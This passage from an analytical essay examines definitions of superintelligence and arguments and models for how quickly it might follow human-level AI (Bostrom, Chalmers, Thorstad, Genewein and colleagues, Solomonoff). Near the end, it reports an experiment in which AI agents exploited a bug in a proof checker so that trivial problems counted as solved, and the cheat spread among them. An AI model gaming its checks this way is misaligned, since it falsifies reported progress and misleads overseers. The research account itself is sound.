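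Bostrom used a similar distinction. In 1998 he described "weak superintelligence" as an intellect with about the same abilities as a human brain but much faster. His example in the 2005 postscript was an upload, a detailed computer copy of a particular person's brain. An upload running on a fast computer would be weakly superintelligent. To make it strongly superintelligent, somebody would also have to improve its architecture until it was functionally superior to a human mind.

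Weak superintelligence does not clearly meet Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence. An upload of an ordinary person, running a thousand times faster than normal, could spend a thousand years of its own time on physics in one calendar year, but that would not obviously make it "much smarter" than the best physicists. This affects the case for a short interval between human-level AI and superintelligence, because Bostrom's argument from the doubling of processor speeds leads only to weak superintelligence.

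### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote his definitions. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

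The speed form is close to weak superintelligence. Chen (2023), in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, quotes Bostrom's figures for an emulation of a human brain. At ten thousand times normal speed, the emulation could read a book in seconds and finish a doctoral thesis in half a day. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

The collective form departs from the earlier papers by allowing a group to qualify without being a single well-integrated intellect. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* explains that present-day companies come closest to this form but don't qualify, because Bostrom reserved the term for systems much more powerful than any current human group. A speed superintelligence only has to be much faster than one person, while a collective one has to far outperform the best existing organisations. Bostrom tied that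 comparison to the early twenty-first century, and remarked that humanity today might look close to superintelligent by the standards of the Pleistocene.

Quality is the hardest of the three to define. *Superintelligence 5* explains it by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a certain cognitive ability with people who lack it. But it is not obvious how to multiply quality by ten, as one can with speed. Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed limiting an AGI to at most ten gigabytes of storage, arguing that with more it could hold an offline copy of Wikipedia and would be "qualitatively superintelligent" through its direct access to all human knowledge. That threshold for superintelligence is much too low, since anybody with Wikipedia on a phone has nearly the same access.

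Bostrom thought that each form could eventually lead to the others. For example, a large group of fast human-level minds is best at work it can divide up, but it could also do the research needed to design a better kind of mind. If so, the difference between weak and strong superintelligence is partly a matter of time, which could be as short as a week or as long as a century.

*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) uses the three forms of superintelligence to argue that there are not two separate stages. It claims that humans have only some of the abilities an AGI would have, and that an AGI could achieve all three forms. AGI and superintelligence would then be the same thing, and the takeoff would be fast by definition. The argument works only because it sets AGI well above the human level. The paper itself ranks human-level AI at or below AGI, so a gap remains between human-level AI and superintelligence,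 and redefining AGI does not show how long that gap will last.

### Google DeepMind's higher threshold

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence much more strictly than Bostrom did in 1998. Their AGI roughly matches the median human, while their ASI must outperform large groups of experts in virtually every domain. For comparison, they describe tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than this group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

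This high threshold avoids a dispute about what counts as one system. A single ASI might run as millions of copies at once, as today's language models do, so it is unclear whether to compare it with one person or with many. The question doesn't matter if the ASI outperforms the best that people can do in any arrangement, from a brilliant individual to a group of the ideal size. Bostrom did not count companies as superintelligences, and under this definition a superintelligence has to outperform them.

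The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools and textbooks improve, so a standard based on human ability would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years of work from a 2010 start would not be enough to build one. But nobody can assemble a group of experts who have only 2010 technology, so any comparison with a real machine will have to rely on estimates.

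They also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same with or without the help of a large group of people. They decided against it because it could be a much higher threshold, as people who use AI might keep contributing far into the superintelligent range. They also thought it invited a mistake, because even if people had no cognitive work left to add, somebody would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

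The gap between the median human and a whole research field is wide, and a system that only matched human experts across a broad range of tasks would fall within it. Genewein and colleagues accept that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, which makes sense, because no single person is an expert in everything. They do not define any further levels within the gap.

A machine much smarter than the best humans in nearly every field, including physics, fiction writing and negotiation, would meet Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence. It might still do worse than thirty thousand physicists working together, in which case it would not be an ASI by Genewein and colleagues' definition. The interval between human-level AI and superintelligence therefore ends later by their definition than by Bostrom's, and two forecasters could disagree about its length simply because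 they use different definitions.

### The theoretical upper limit

Above ASI, Genewein and colleagues place Universal AI, the theoretical limit of machine intelligence. It is the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, whose formula is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment with a task in it, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another gets about a thousandth of the weight.

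Hutter's formal version of this agent, AIXI, treats every environment that a computer could simulate as a possible description of the world, and gives simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation, it updates those probabilities in favour of the environments that predicted what it saw. It then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, since it gathers information whenever it expects doing so to increase its later rewards.

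AIXI is optimal only on average, and a specialised program can beat it on a particular set of tests. No computer can run it exactly. Programs can approximate it, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that AIXI would be superintelligent with enough computing power and would, as best anyone could tell, destroy the world, but that that much computing power was physically impossible. Universal AI establishes that intelligence, by this measure, has an upper limit. How close a real machine could get to that limit is still unknown.

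### Ten thousand fast copies

Copies and speed matter because computers differ from brains in several ways. Genewein and colleagues note that extra computing power lets a program take in information faster, think faster and hold more in its working memory. People can pause a program or move it to a better computer, and identical copies can directly share the changes that learning makes to their internal settings. These advantages all grow as computers improve.

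According to Bostrom's figures, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, hardware components are ten million times faster than neurons, and signals travel between them about two million times faster. These figures do not measure how much faster a machine would think because, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy caution, clock speed alone does not determine performance, and the brain does far more of its processing in parallel.

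Genewein and colleagues also mention possible disadvantages of digital minds. Analog computation could in principle use less energy than digital computation. They also cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that people can take in and pass on so little information that they have to form deep models and abstractions to understand one another. Machines with much faster connections might not need such abstractions and so might never learn to form them.

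Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a system with the abilities of a median person, each fifty times faster than a person. If the copies keep human working hours, about 2,000 a year, they do 10,000 × 50 = 500,000 person-years of work in one calendar year. If they run around the clock, they work 8,760 hours a year and do about 2.2 million person-years of work.

Even the lower figure equals ten years of work by 50,000 people, a group of the size Genewein and colleagues describe, and the machines finish in a tenth of the time. By amount and speed of work, the system is right at the threshold for ASI. But the people in that group are experts, and the copies have only median ability. Half a million years of work by people with no talent for mathematics might not produce what a few good mathematicians could do in ten years. If every copy were an expert, the comparison would be much closer.

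| Definition | Does the company's system count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence (Bostrom's 1998 definition) | Probably not | No copy is smarter than the best humans, and the group may not be one intellect |
| Weak superhumanity, speed superintelligence | Probably | Each copy is fifty times faster than a person, if that is fast enough |
| Collective superintelligence | Unclear | The group would have to far outperform every existing organisation |
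| Strong superhumanity, quality superintelligence | No | Each copy is the same kind of mind as before |
| Chalmers's AI+ | No | He treats speed and intelligence as independent |
| ASI (Google DeepMind) | Probably not | The copies would have to outperform experts |

One copy at normal speed would be human-level by most definitions. The company could get from there to the system in the example by adding computing power, without changing the program, provided that the hardware can run each copy fifty times faster. If copies and speed count towards superintelligence, the second stage could begin as soon as the company installs enough computers; otherwise, it could run this system for decades without leaving the first stage.

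The system in the example needs 500,000 times the computing power of one copy at human speed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer who could at first afford only one copy would need almost six years to run the full system, but one who already owned enough computers could run it immediately.

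Counting person-years doesn't distinguish between running more copies and running each copy faster, and the difference is important. A single copy running 500,000 times faster than a person would do as much total work as the system in the example. But it could complete a ten-year chain of human reasoning in about ten minutes, while the system in the example would need about ten weeks. A group of 500,000 copies running at human speed would still need ten years unless they found a way to divide up the reasoning. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do almost anything a comparable group can do, at least as well, because it doesn't have to split up the work or communicate between members. Groups often gain from their members' different knowledge and approaches, but 10,000 copies of one program start out with the same knowledge and approach.

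More work does not always bring proportionally more results, either. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Another, who had worked on graphene, thought the easy discoveries had already been made. The first graphene experiment, which led to a Nobel prize, needed little more than a flake of graphene and a few wires. Some years later, a publishable experiment might require a stack of several perfectly clean layers, which was extremely hard to make.

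The estimate is rough, since it relies on lists of important discoveries, and people may be slow to recognise recent ones. But the explanation matters for the company's system. If the cause is the difficulty of organising human scientists, copies that share everything they learn might avoid many of those problems. If discoveries are getting harder, the machines will face that difficulty too, and their 500,000 person-years will achieve less than we might expect from the number.

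### Limits on any superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues insist that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Physics limits how fast information can travel, how little energy computation can use and how much information can fit in a given space. Even at the speed of light, a message takes about a fifteenth of a second to travel along the earth's surface to the opposite side. To a mind running a million times faster than a person's, that would feel like more than eighteen hours. Bostrom suggested that such a mind might cope with the slowness of the outside world by being very small or by living in a virtual world.

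Experiments also take time. Unless a machine can simulate an organism or an economy precisely enough, it has to wait for the real one to respond. The tenfold speed in the definition of ASI is therefore hard to take literally, since a study that follows patients for ten years takes ten years whoever designs it. Building things also takes time, energy and materials. Measurements are never perfectly precise, so some events would remain unpredictable. There are logical limits too, since no program can work out for every program whether it will ever stop running. Some problems may also need an impractical amount of computing in the worst case, although approximate solutions are often good enough.

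These limits are little help in predicting whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular goal. Genewein and colleagues give the examples of "curing" ageing, simulating a full human brain and restoring the pre-industrial climate. They are not certain that an ASI could do any of these, but the limits they list do not easily rule them out. In 2003 Bostrom was more confident. He expected a superintelligence to develop ways of eliminating ageing and disease, and found it hard to think of any problem that it could not at least help to solve. His definition does not settle the matter, because a machine could be much better than every human biologist even if some of the problems they work on have no solution.

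## Why superintelligence was expected to follow

Good's 1965 argument began with a machine that was already far more intelligent than people, and Vinge offered little support for his claim that better machines would arrive shortly after human-equivalent ones. Chalmers tried to fill this gap in 2010. He set out the argument as a series of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

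### Three premises

To AI and AI+, which start at the average person and just above the most intelligent one, Chalmers adds AI++, or superintelligence, which is at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++ (the amplification premise).

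Here, "before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to halt research.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to copy it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. In both arguments, the human brain is proof that this level of intelligence is possible. There is no natural example of a higher level, so the extension and amplification premises need a different kind of support.

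The extension premise depends on how people first build human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, because there is no obvious way to improve it so that it produces more intelligent children. Programmers, however, can improve almost any program, and researchers who built human-level AI with a learning algorithm could presumably improve the algorithm or let it learn for longer. If human-level AI comes from a method like that, AI+ should follow.

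The argument depends mostly on its definition of an extendible method. Once a method counts as extendible, AI+ follows almost automatically, so the main question is whether a method that improved steadily up to the human level would keep improving beyond it. The history of software is a reason to expect so, though nobody had tested this on a program as capable as a person.

Chalmers supports the amplification premise by making Good's reasoning explicit. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its designers by some margin, it should be able to design a machine that exceeds it by a similar margin, and that machine can do the same. Enough of these steps lead to AI++. The steps should also be quick, because these machines would run on hardware much faster than a brain.

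### The proportionality thesis

This chain of machines depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the amplification argument, but shows that it could fail if a 10 percent increase in intelligence led to only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on.

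Suppose the human designers score 100 on some measure of intelligence and their first AI+ scores 110. If the percentage gain halves with each generation, its successors score about 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9. Machines go on designing better machines forever, but none reaches 122. If every generation instead gains the full 10 percent, the eighth machine scores more than twice as high as the human designers, and the forty-ninth more than a hundred times as high, the multiple Chalmers gives as an example of superintelligence. In an intermediate case, each machine adds the same 10 points. Scores then rise without limit, but it takes 990 generations to reach the hundredfold machine.

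The thesis therefore has to hold for only 49 generations if each is 10 percent more intelligent than the last. It also has to hold on a sensible scale. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. "10 percent more intelligent" means little until the points on the scale are defined.

Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that does not depend on general intelligence, in answer to critics who doubt that it exists. This version requires one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and another that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, which rises along with the first. It is easier to apply to machines with uneven abilities, but it can fail in an additional way, because programs might become steadily better at writing programs without becoming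 much better at science or at waging war.

As evidence for the proportionality thesis, Chalmers compares Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that the ratio would hold through a long series of machines. He also objects that the example switches from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. These objections leave the thesis with very little evidence, though they do not show that it is false.

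The proportionality thesis has had less attention than it deserves. Chalmers replied in 2012 to 26 papers about his argument and was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on the thesis. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) took up much the same question under the name "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and remarked that such questions had received little attention.

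### Bostrom's four reasons

One of Bostrom's four reasons from 1998, the feedback loop in which AIs help to build better AIs, amounts to the amplification premise, but it does not account for diminishing returns. The other three (faster hardware, more funding and the copying of skills) mostly support the extension premise and would apply even if no machine ever designed another.

The hardware argument can be tested because Bostrom gives a rate of one doubling every 18 months. Three doublings, which might be what he meant by "a few", would take four and a half years and make a human-level program only eight times faster. Ten would take 15 years and make it 1,024 times faster, but it would still be only weakly superintelligent, and no better at any task where the difficulty is having the right idea rather than enough time.

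The doublings were also in doubt. Bostrom wrote in the same paper that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power, probably had little predictive value beyond about 2012. Computers were due to match the lower estimate of the brain's power in 2008. Even if human-level AI had arrived that year, fewer than three of the ten doublings would have come before 2012. By 2000 he had also noticed that the fastest new computers gained their power from having many processors rather than much faster ones. A brain-like program splits well across processors, so extra processors might still speed it up somewhat, but they might be more useful for running extra copies.

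Bostrom thought funding would rise once AI reached human level, because improvements to it would become far more valuable. But he concluded that even massive extra funding would buy only a modest increase in computing power in the short term, given that the US government had ordered a computer twice as fast as any in existence at a cost of $94 million. Much of the rise in funding has also come before human-level AI. According to Genewein and colleagues, investment in computing hardware for AI has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade, which compounds to more than nine thousandfold. Any further surge after human-level AI arrives would therefore start from a very high base.

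The copying of skills is probably the best of the three reasons to expect superintelligence to follow. A person who wants to be both a leading chemist and a leading lawyer has to spend years on each, whereas a machine that could combine the best skills of many specialised machines would soon have a breadth that no person has. Bostrom acknowledged that this depends on how the machines work, since their skills may not be separable. Copying also spreads only the skills that some machine already has. It could produce a system as good as the best specialist machine in every field, but surpassing those specialists would require someone to improve the original machines.

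### The scale of minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that the distance between a dull person and a genius seems enormous because people mostly compare themselves with one another. In a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the entire range from village idiot to Einstein "fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human". He compared the differences that intelligence tests measure to millimetres of height among giants.

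He had a biological reason for thinking people are so alike. If an adaptation needs ten genes and only half the population carries each one, about one individual in 1,024 has the full set. Complex adaptations can therefore evolve only from genes that nearly everybody shares, so the village idiot and Einstein must have had brains of the same basic design.

Yudkowsky used the dot to argue that people underestimate the power of intelligence, because the word makes them think of a clever professor when they should think of what separates humans from mice. That comparison does not show how much room there is above the human level. His essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, adds this with a diagram that places the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end of a line that continues to the right. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets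 The Rising Mouse* (2017) discusses what this means for forecasting. Whether one counts neurons or the work evolution had to do, the step from mouse to chimp is immense and the step from an average person to Einstein is trivial, so forecasters should not treat them as equal. There would seem to be no reason for a technology that had advanced from mouse to village idiot to pause before reaching Einstein's level, or to stop after passing it.

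Katja Grace, who also led the surveys of AI researchers, thinks this reasoning is wrong. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) accepts that human brains are nearly identical in design but denies that this makes the human range easy to cross. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slow ones have something broken, such as a fuel tank, and an afternoon of tinkering could fix one. Turning the first motor car into a rocket car, however, might take two centuries. Somebody building a car from scratch would therefore be wrong to conclude that once it reaches the speed of the slowest rocket car, it will soon match the fastest.

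A cognitively impaired person may have nearly all of Einstein's design with some faults, while a machine that performs equally badly may have none of it. Grace adds that a dead person's brain is also very similar to a living one, yet AI passed the level of the dead long ago without quickly reaching the level of the living. Harmful mutations could keep human intelligence spread over a wide range however hard it was to design a better brain, so the existence of that range is little evidence of how hard it is to cross.

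Yudkowsky's point about shared genes supports this objection, because it explains why the least and most intelligent people would be worse and better copies of one design. The record since then is mixed. Go programs went from strong amateur to superhuman in months, but general-purpose systems have spent years within the human range, and Yudkowsky has conceded that he underestimated how long they would take to cross it. Those years are still a small part of AI's history since the 1950s.

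The picture also assumes that every mind can be ranked on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against such linear models and predicts that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. A machine that proves theorems but fails at everyday chores has no clear position between the village idiot and Einstein. This objection does not affect the more modest claim that the human level has no special importance for an engineer. That claim is a reason not to expect progress to stop there, but it does not show that progress beyond it would be easy.

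### Self-improvement below the human level

Chalmers pointed out that runaway improvement could in principle start before machines match people, although the two-stage path assumes otherwise. A system far less intelligent than a person could start it by improving itself or designing something better. The process would pass through human-level AI and AI+ on the way to AI++, but nobody would have to build a human-level machine first. Chalmers doubted that such a system existed, since the clearest example of an intelligence able to create a greater one was humanity itself.

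Partial examples of AI improving AI now exist. Genewein and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to search for better programs. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices and improvements to the circuits of production chips. Other AI systems help to plan experiments and create training data for their successors. People still direct this work, so it is only a weak form of recursive self-improvement.

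An early start to the feedback loop could either shorten or lengthen the interval. The loop may already be running fast when machines reach the human level, so that they pass it without pausing. But if AI has been doing much of the research for years by then, human-level AI adds less than it would have if people had worked alone until that point. Bostrom's feedback argument treats human level as the point where the boost begins, which now looks too late.

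### Limits near the human level

The extension premise would fail if people were already about as intelligent as anything can be. Chalmers considers this possibility and two weaker ones. Humans might be at a local peak, where small improvements can't lead to better minds, or people's ability to create intelligence might happen to stop at their own level. He finds none of these very plausible. It would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit of intelligence. Minds can also vary in an enormous number of ways, so a designer at a local peak has many directions to try and, unlike evolution, can go straight to a promising design that is quite different.

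These replies are persuasive about an absolute limit, but less so about the methods people actually use. Chalmers's example of a method that might stop at the human level is brain emulation, the detailed copying of a human brain in software. Beyond a certain point, a more accurate emulation is just a more accurate copy of the same person. He answers that emulations would help people find a different method. They could run on faster computers or work in large groups, and researchers could do experiments on them that would be impossible on a living brain. So emulation could eventually lead to AI+, but only after some further discovery.

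AI has since advanced through machine learning, which Chalmers classed as extendible. But today's systems learn largely from what people have written, which raises the worry about emulation in a new form. Systems trained on human concepts may become very good at recombining them but remain unable to form new ones from raw observation, a limit Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. They imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but text containing only knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could arrive at general relativity, since it would lack even calculus and the idea of universal gravitation.

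No one has run that experiment at full scale, and recent results do not settle the matter. One would expect a machine to be able to prove a conjecture that people stated, using concepts that people already had, whether or not the barrier exists. Machines can go beyond their human examples in some areas. The program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, but the rules of a game supply all the concepts needed to score it. If the barrier exists elsewhere, individual machines could stop improving near the human level on work that needs new concepts, while remaining much faster than people at everything else.

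### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts the hypothesis that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond that of people. He considers this an extraordinary claim, for which its defenders should produce extraordinary evidence.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy ones are caught first and each later catch takes longer. Drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and for less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The semiconductor industry kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by spending vastly more money and labour, because the productivity of its research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad uses this increase to dispute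 a further argument in Bostrom's 2014 book, which took the doubling of computer power as a sign of what roughly constant effort could achieve.

Thorstad argues that even if machines were better researchers than people, easy discoveries would still run short, because the shortage comes from the problem and not from whoever works on it. Genewein and colleagues agree that AI research will probably get harder, but argue that the supply of artificial researchers could grow faster than the difficulty. Semiconductor research became eighteen times harder over four decades, and training eighteen times as many human scientists takes many years. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a figure that includes growth in spending on hardware, running eighteen times as many artificial researchers would take a little over a year. At their more cautious estimate, in which the cost of running a fixed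 AI workload falls fourfold each year, it would take about two years to run that many at the same cost, which is still short compared with four decades.

The comparison favours Genewein and colleagues where research consists mostly of thinking. They accept that artificial researchers would still have to run experiments, and having more researchers does not speed up a large training run or the construction of a chip factory. Thorstad illustrates such bottlenecks with a process in which nine-tenths of the work can become faster without limit and one-tenth cannot change at all. The whole process can then become at most ten times faster. He also notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across and that denser chips are harder to cool. These are good reasons to expect slower growth, but the process in Thorstad's example could still become almost ten times faster.

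Thorstad's final reason is that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in hardware.

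Part of this evidence depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, and 800 points to about a hundred to one. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers raised this difficulty about rescaled measures. Without an agreed measure, nobody can say whether intelligence has grown linearly or exponentially, so the ratings cannot refute the proportionality thesis, and the story about Turing cannot establish it.

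Thorstad's case is strongest against a superintelligence as far above people as people are above mice. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Such research might be enough to build a machine clearly better than the best human scientists, negotiators and programmers. That machine would fall well short of AI++, but it could meet Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence.

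### Four pathways and seven frictions

In a Google DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to ASI. The first is scaling, in which developers would build larger models and give them more data and computing power, as they have done for the past decade. The second is a change of paradigm, such as a new architecture or a new way of learning. The third is the formation of groups of many human-level systems, which together achieve far more than any could alone. The fourth is recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The pathways are compatible, and progress on one could help the others.

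Scaling and new paradigms are versions of the extension premise, because people could make all the improvements themselves. Recursive improvement is the only pathway that needs amplification. It can work through better code and chips, through data, when a model's successors learn from its best work, and through specialisation, which frees resources for a group's further growth. Groups need neither premise, since every member could stay at the human level. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to ASI.

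If the proportionality thesis failed, superintelligence might still arrive through more computing power or through groups of machines working together, but both routes are uncertain. More computing power does not help much with a brute-force search, even in chess, and most progress has come from better search methods. It is also unclear how much a group of near-identical machines would gain from working together, though a manager that could talk to every employee at once would at least save a good deal of bureaucracy.

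Genewein and colleagues also list seven frictions that could slow or stop progress, without claiming to know how serious each would be. They bear on different parts of the argument:

| Friction | What could go wrong | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Developers run out of good training data | Extension |
| Economic and natural resources | Money, chips or energy cannot keep pace with demand | Extension and amplification |
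| Limits of neural networks | Large trained networks cannot reach AGI | Equivalence |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Amplification |
| Abstraction barrier | AI cannot form new concepts from raw data | Extension |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can measure superhuman general ability quickly enough | Amplification |
| Deliberate slowdown | Governments or the public hold development back | None of the premises; it is a defeater |

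The data wall matters most for scaling. By one estimate, developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade, and models that train repeatedly on their own raw output can get worse. Developers might get around this by having a model use extra computing power to improve its answers and then training the next model on the improved versions, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games. This requires a way to tell which answers are better, so it runs into the evaluation problem.

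The amplification premise also has a weak point in evaluation, which Chalmers did not discuss at length. A machine that designs a successor needs a reliable way to measure whether the successor is more intelligent. Otherwise, the chain may drift towards machines that only score well on tests. People can check a superhuman chess program by watching it win, but no comparable test exists for general ability. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although some agents denounced the cheating and eventually organised a boycott. An automated research programme with a similar bug could report rapid progress for some time without making any.

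Lack of resources is harder to classify. Chalmers counted it as a defeater, but also allowed that a severe enough shortage might mean the ability to build better machines had never existed. The limits of neural networks threaten the equivalence premise first, but if a network reached AGI and could go no further, that would threaten the extension premise too.

Deliberate slowdown is compatible with all three premises, since people would be choosing not to build something they could build. Chalmers thought that if superintelligence did not arrive, the most likely reason was that people lacked the motivation to build it or actively prevented it. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, someone asked whether the government might try to prevent AI or AI+ because of the danger. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only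 make it more likely that a foreign power developed them first.

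## Models and estimates of how long the interval would last

Chalmers allowed decades for the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, and Bostrom in 2003 thought it might take days. The length of the interval depends on how quickly machines add to the research that improves them, and on how quickly that research gets harder. Until about 2025, people could only put these rates into equations or ask experts to guess. They now also have measurements, but only of machines that have not yet passed the human level at everything.

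### Solomonoff's milestones and equations

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, divided the development of AI into lettered milestones. Milestone E is a machine with roughly a human's ability to solve problems in the fields it was designed for, such as mathematics and science. At Milestone F, machines have about the capacity of the whole computer science community, which he equated with ten thousand Milestone E machines. At Milestone G, they have many times that capacity.

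Solomonoff thought that getting from E to F should not take much more than ten years, because the price of computing was halving every four years or so and the artificial computer scientists would help to build more of their kind. For the step to G he wrote down two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, both equal to 1 at the start. Let R be the yearly spending on machines, measured so that R = 1 would buy a second community in one year at the starting price. Then

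dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In Solomonoff's model, the research community grows as fast as money can buy computing power, and computing power per dollar grows at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set the constant of proportionality, A, to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community of the original size would double computing power per dollar every four years.

To solve the equations, rewrite the second as dx/dt = Acx and divide it by the first, which gives dx/dc = Ac/R. Starting from c = 1 and x = 1, this integrates to x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Substituting that into the first equation gives

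dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because the growth rate depends on the square of c, doubling c once it is large quadruples the rate. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, and c reaches infinity in a finite time. Solomonoff gave that time as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so spending a hundred times less makes the wait less than five times longer. Integrating the equation exactly gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years, a negligible difference of about a tenth of a year.

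Solomonoff considered R = 0.1 realistic. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. After forty more years of falling prices, they would cost $100 million, and $10 million would buy a tenth of a community each year. His interval is about 21 years, with ten years from E to F and 11 from F to G.

Most of those last 11 years would seem uneventful. With R = 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double and another 4.5 to reach ten times its original size. It then reaches a hundred times its original size in about one more year, and all further growth takes six weeks. If computing had kept getting cheaper at the old rate, with no help from the machines, the same budget would have taken about 30 years to support a community a hundred times the original size.

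His timetable is slightly inconsistent. If c = 1 stands for the human community alone, machines match it only when c reaches 2, more than five years into the calculation. Milestone G would then follow F by less than six years. In a note added to the paper, Solomonoff wrote that he might have underestimated the cost of hardware by a factor of 3 to 10, but that he had probably overestimated the amount needed by at least the same factor, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas far better than separate scientists can.

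### What the infinity means

Solomonoff wrote that infinities like this one usually show that the equations stop being valid near them, and he did not expect anything to become infinite. The assumption he trusted least was that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He concluded only that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

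*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defends such models on similar grounds, arguing that a curve that heads for infinity can describe a process well over many orders of magnitude before some limit takes over. The paper also points out that these models describe an explosion in the amount of research labour rather than in intelligence. Solomonoff's c could reach 100 without any machine having a thought beyond a good computer scientist. In Bostrom's later terms, this is collective superintelligence, and the equations do not model the quality of intelligence.

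The equations also treat improvement as continuous, whereas machines improve in steps. Somebody has to design and manufacture a new chip, or train a new model, before it can help produce the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time needed for one such cycle the generation time, and proves that capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit before any given date, so capability can grow faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite.

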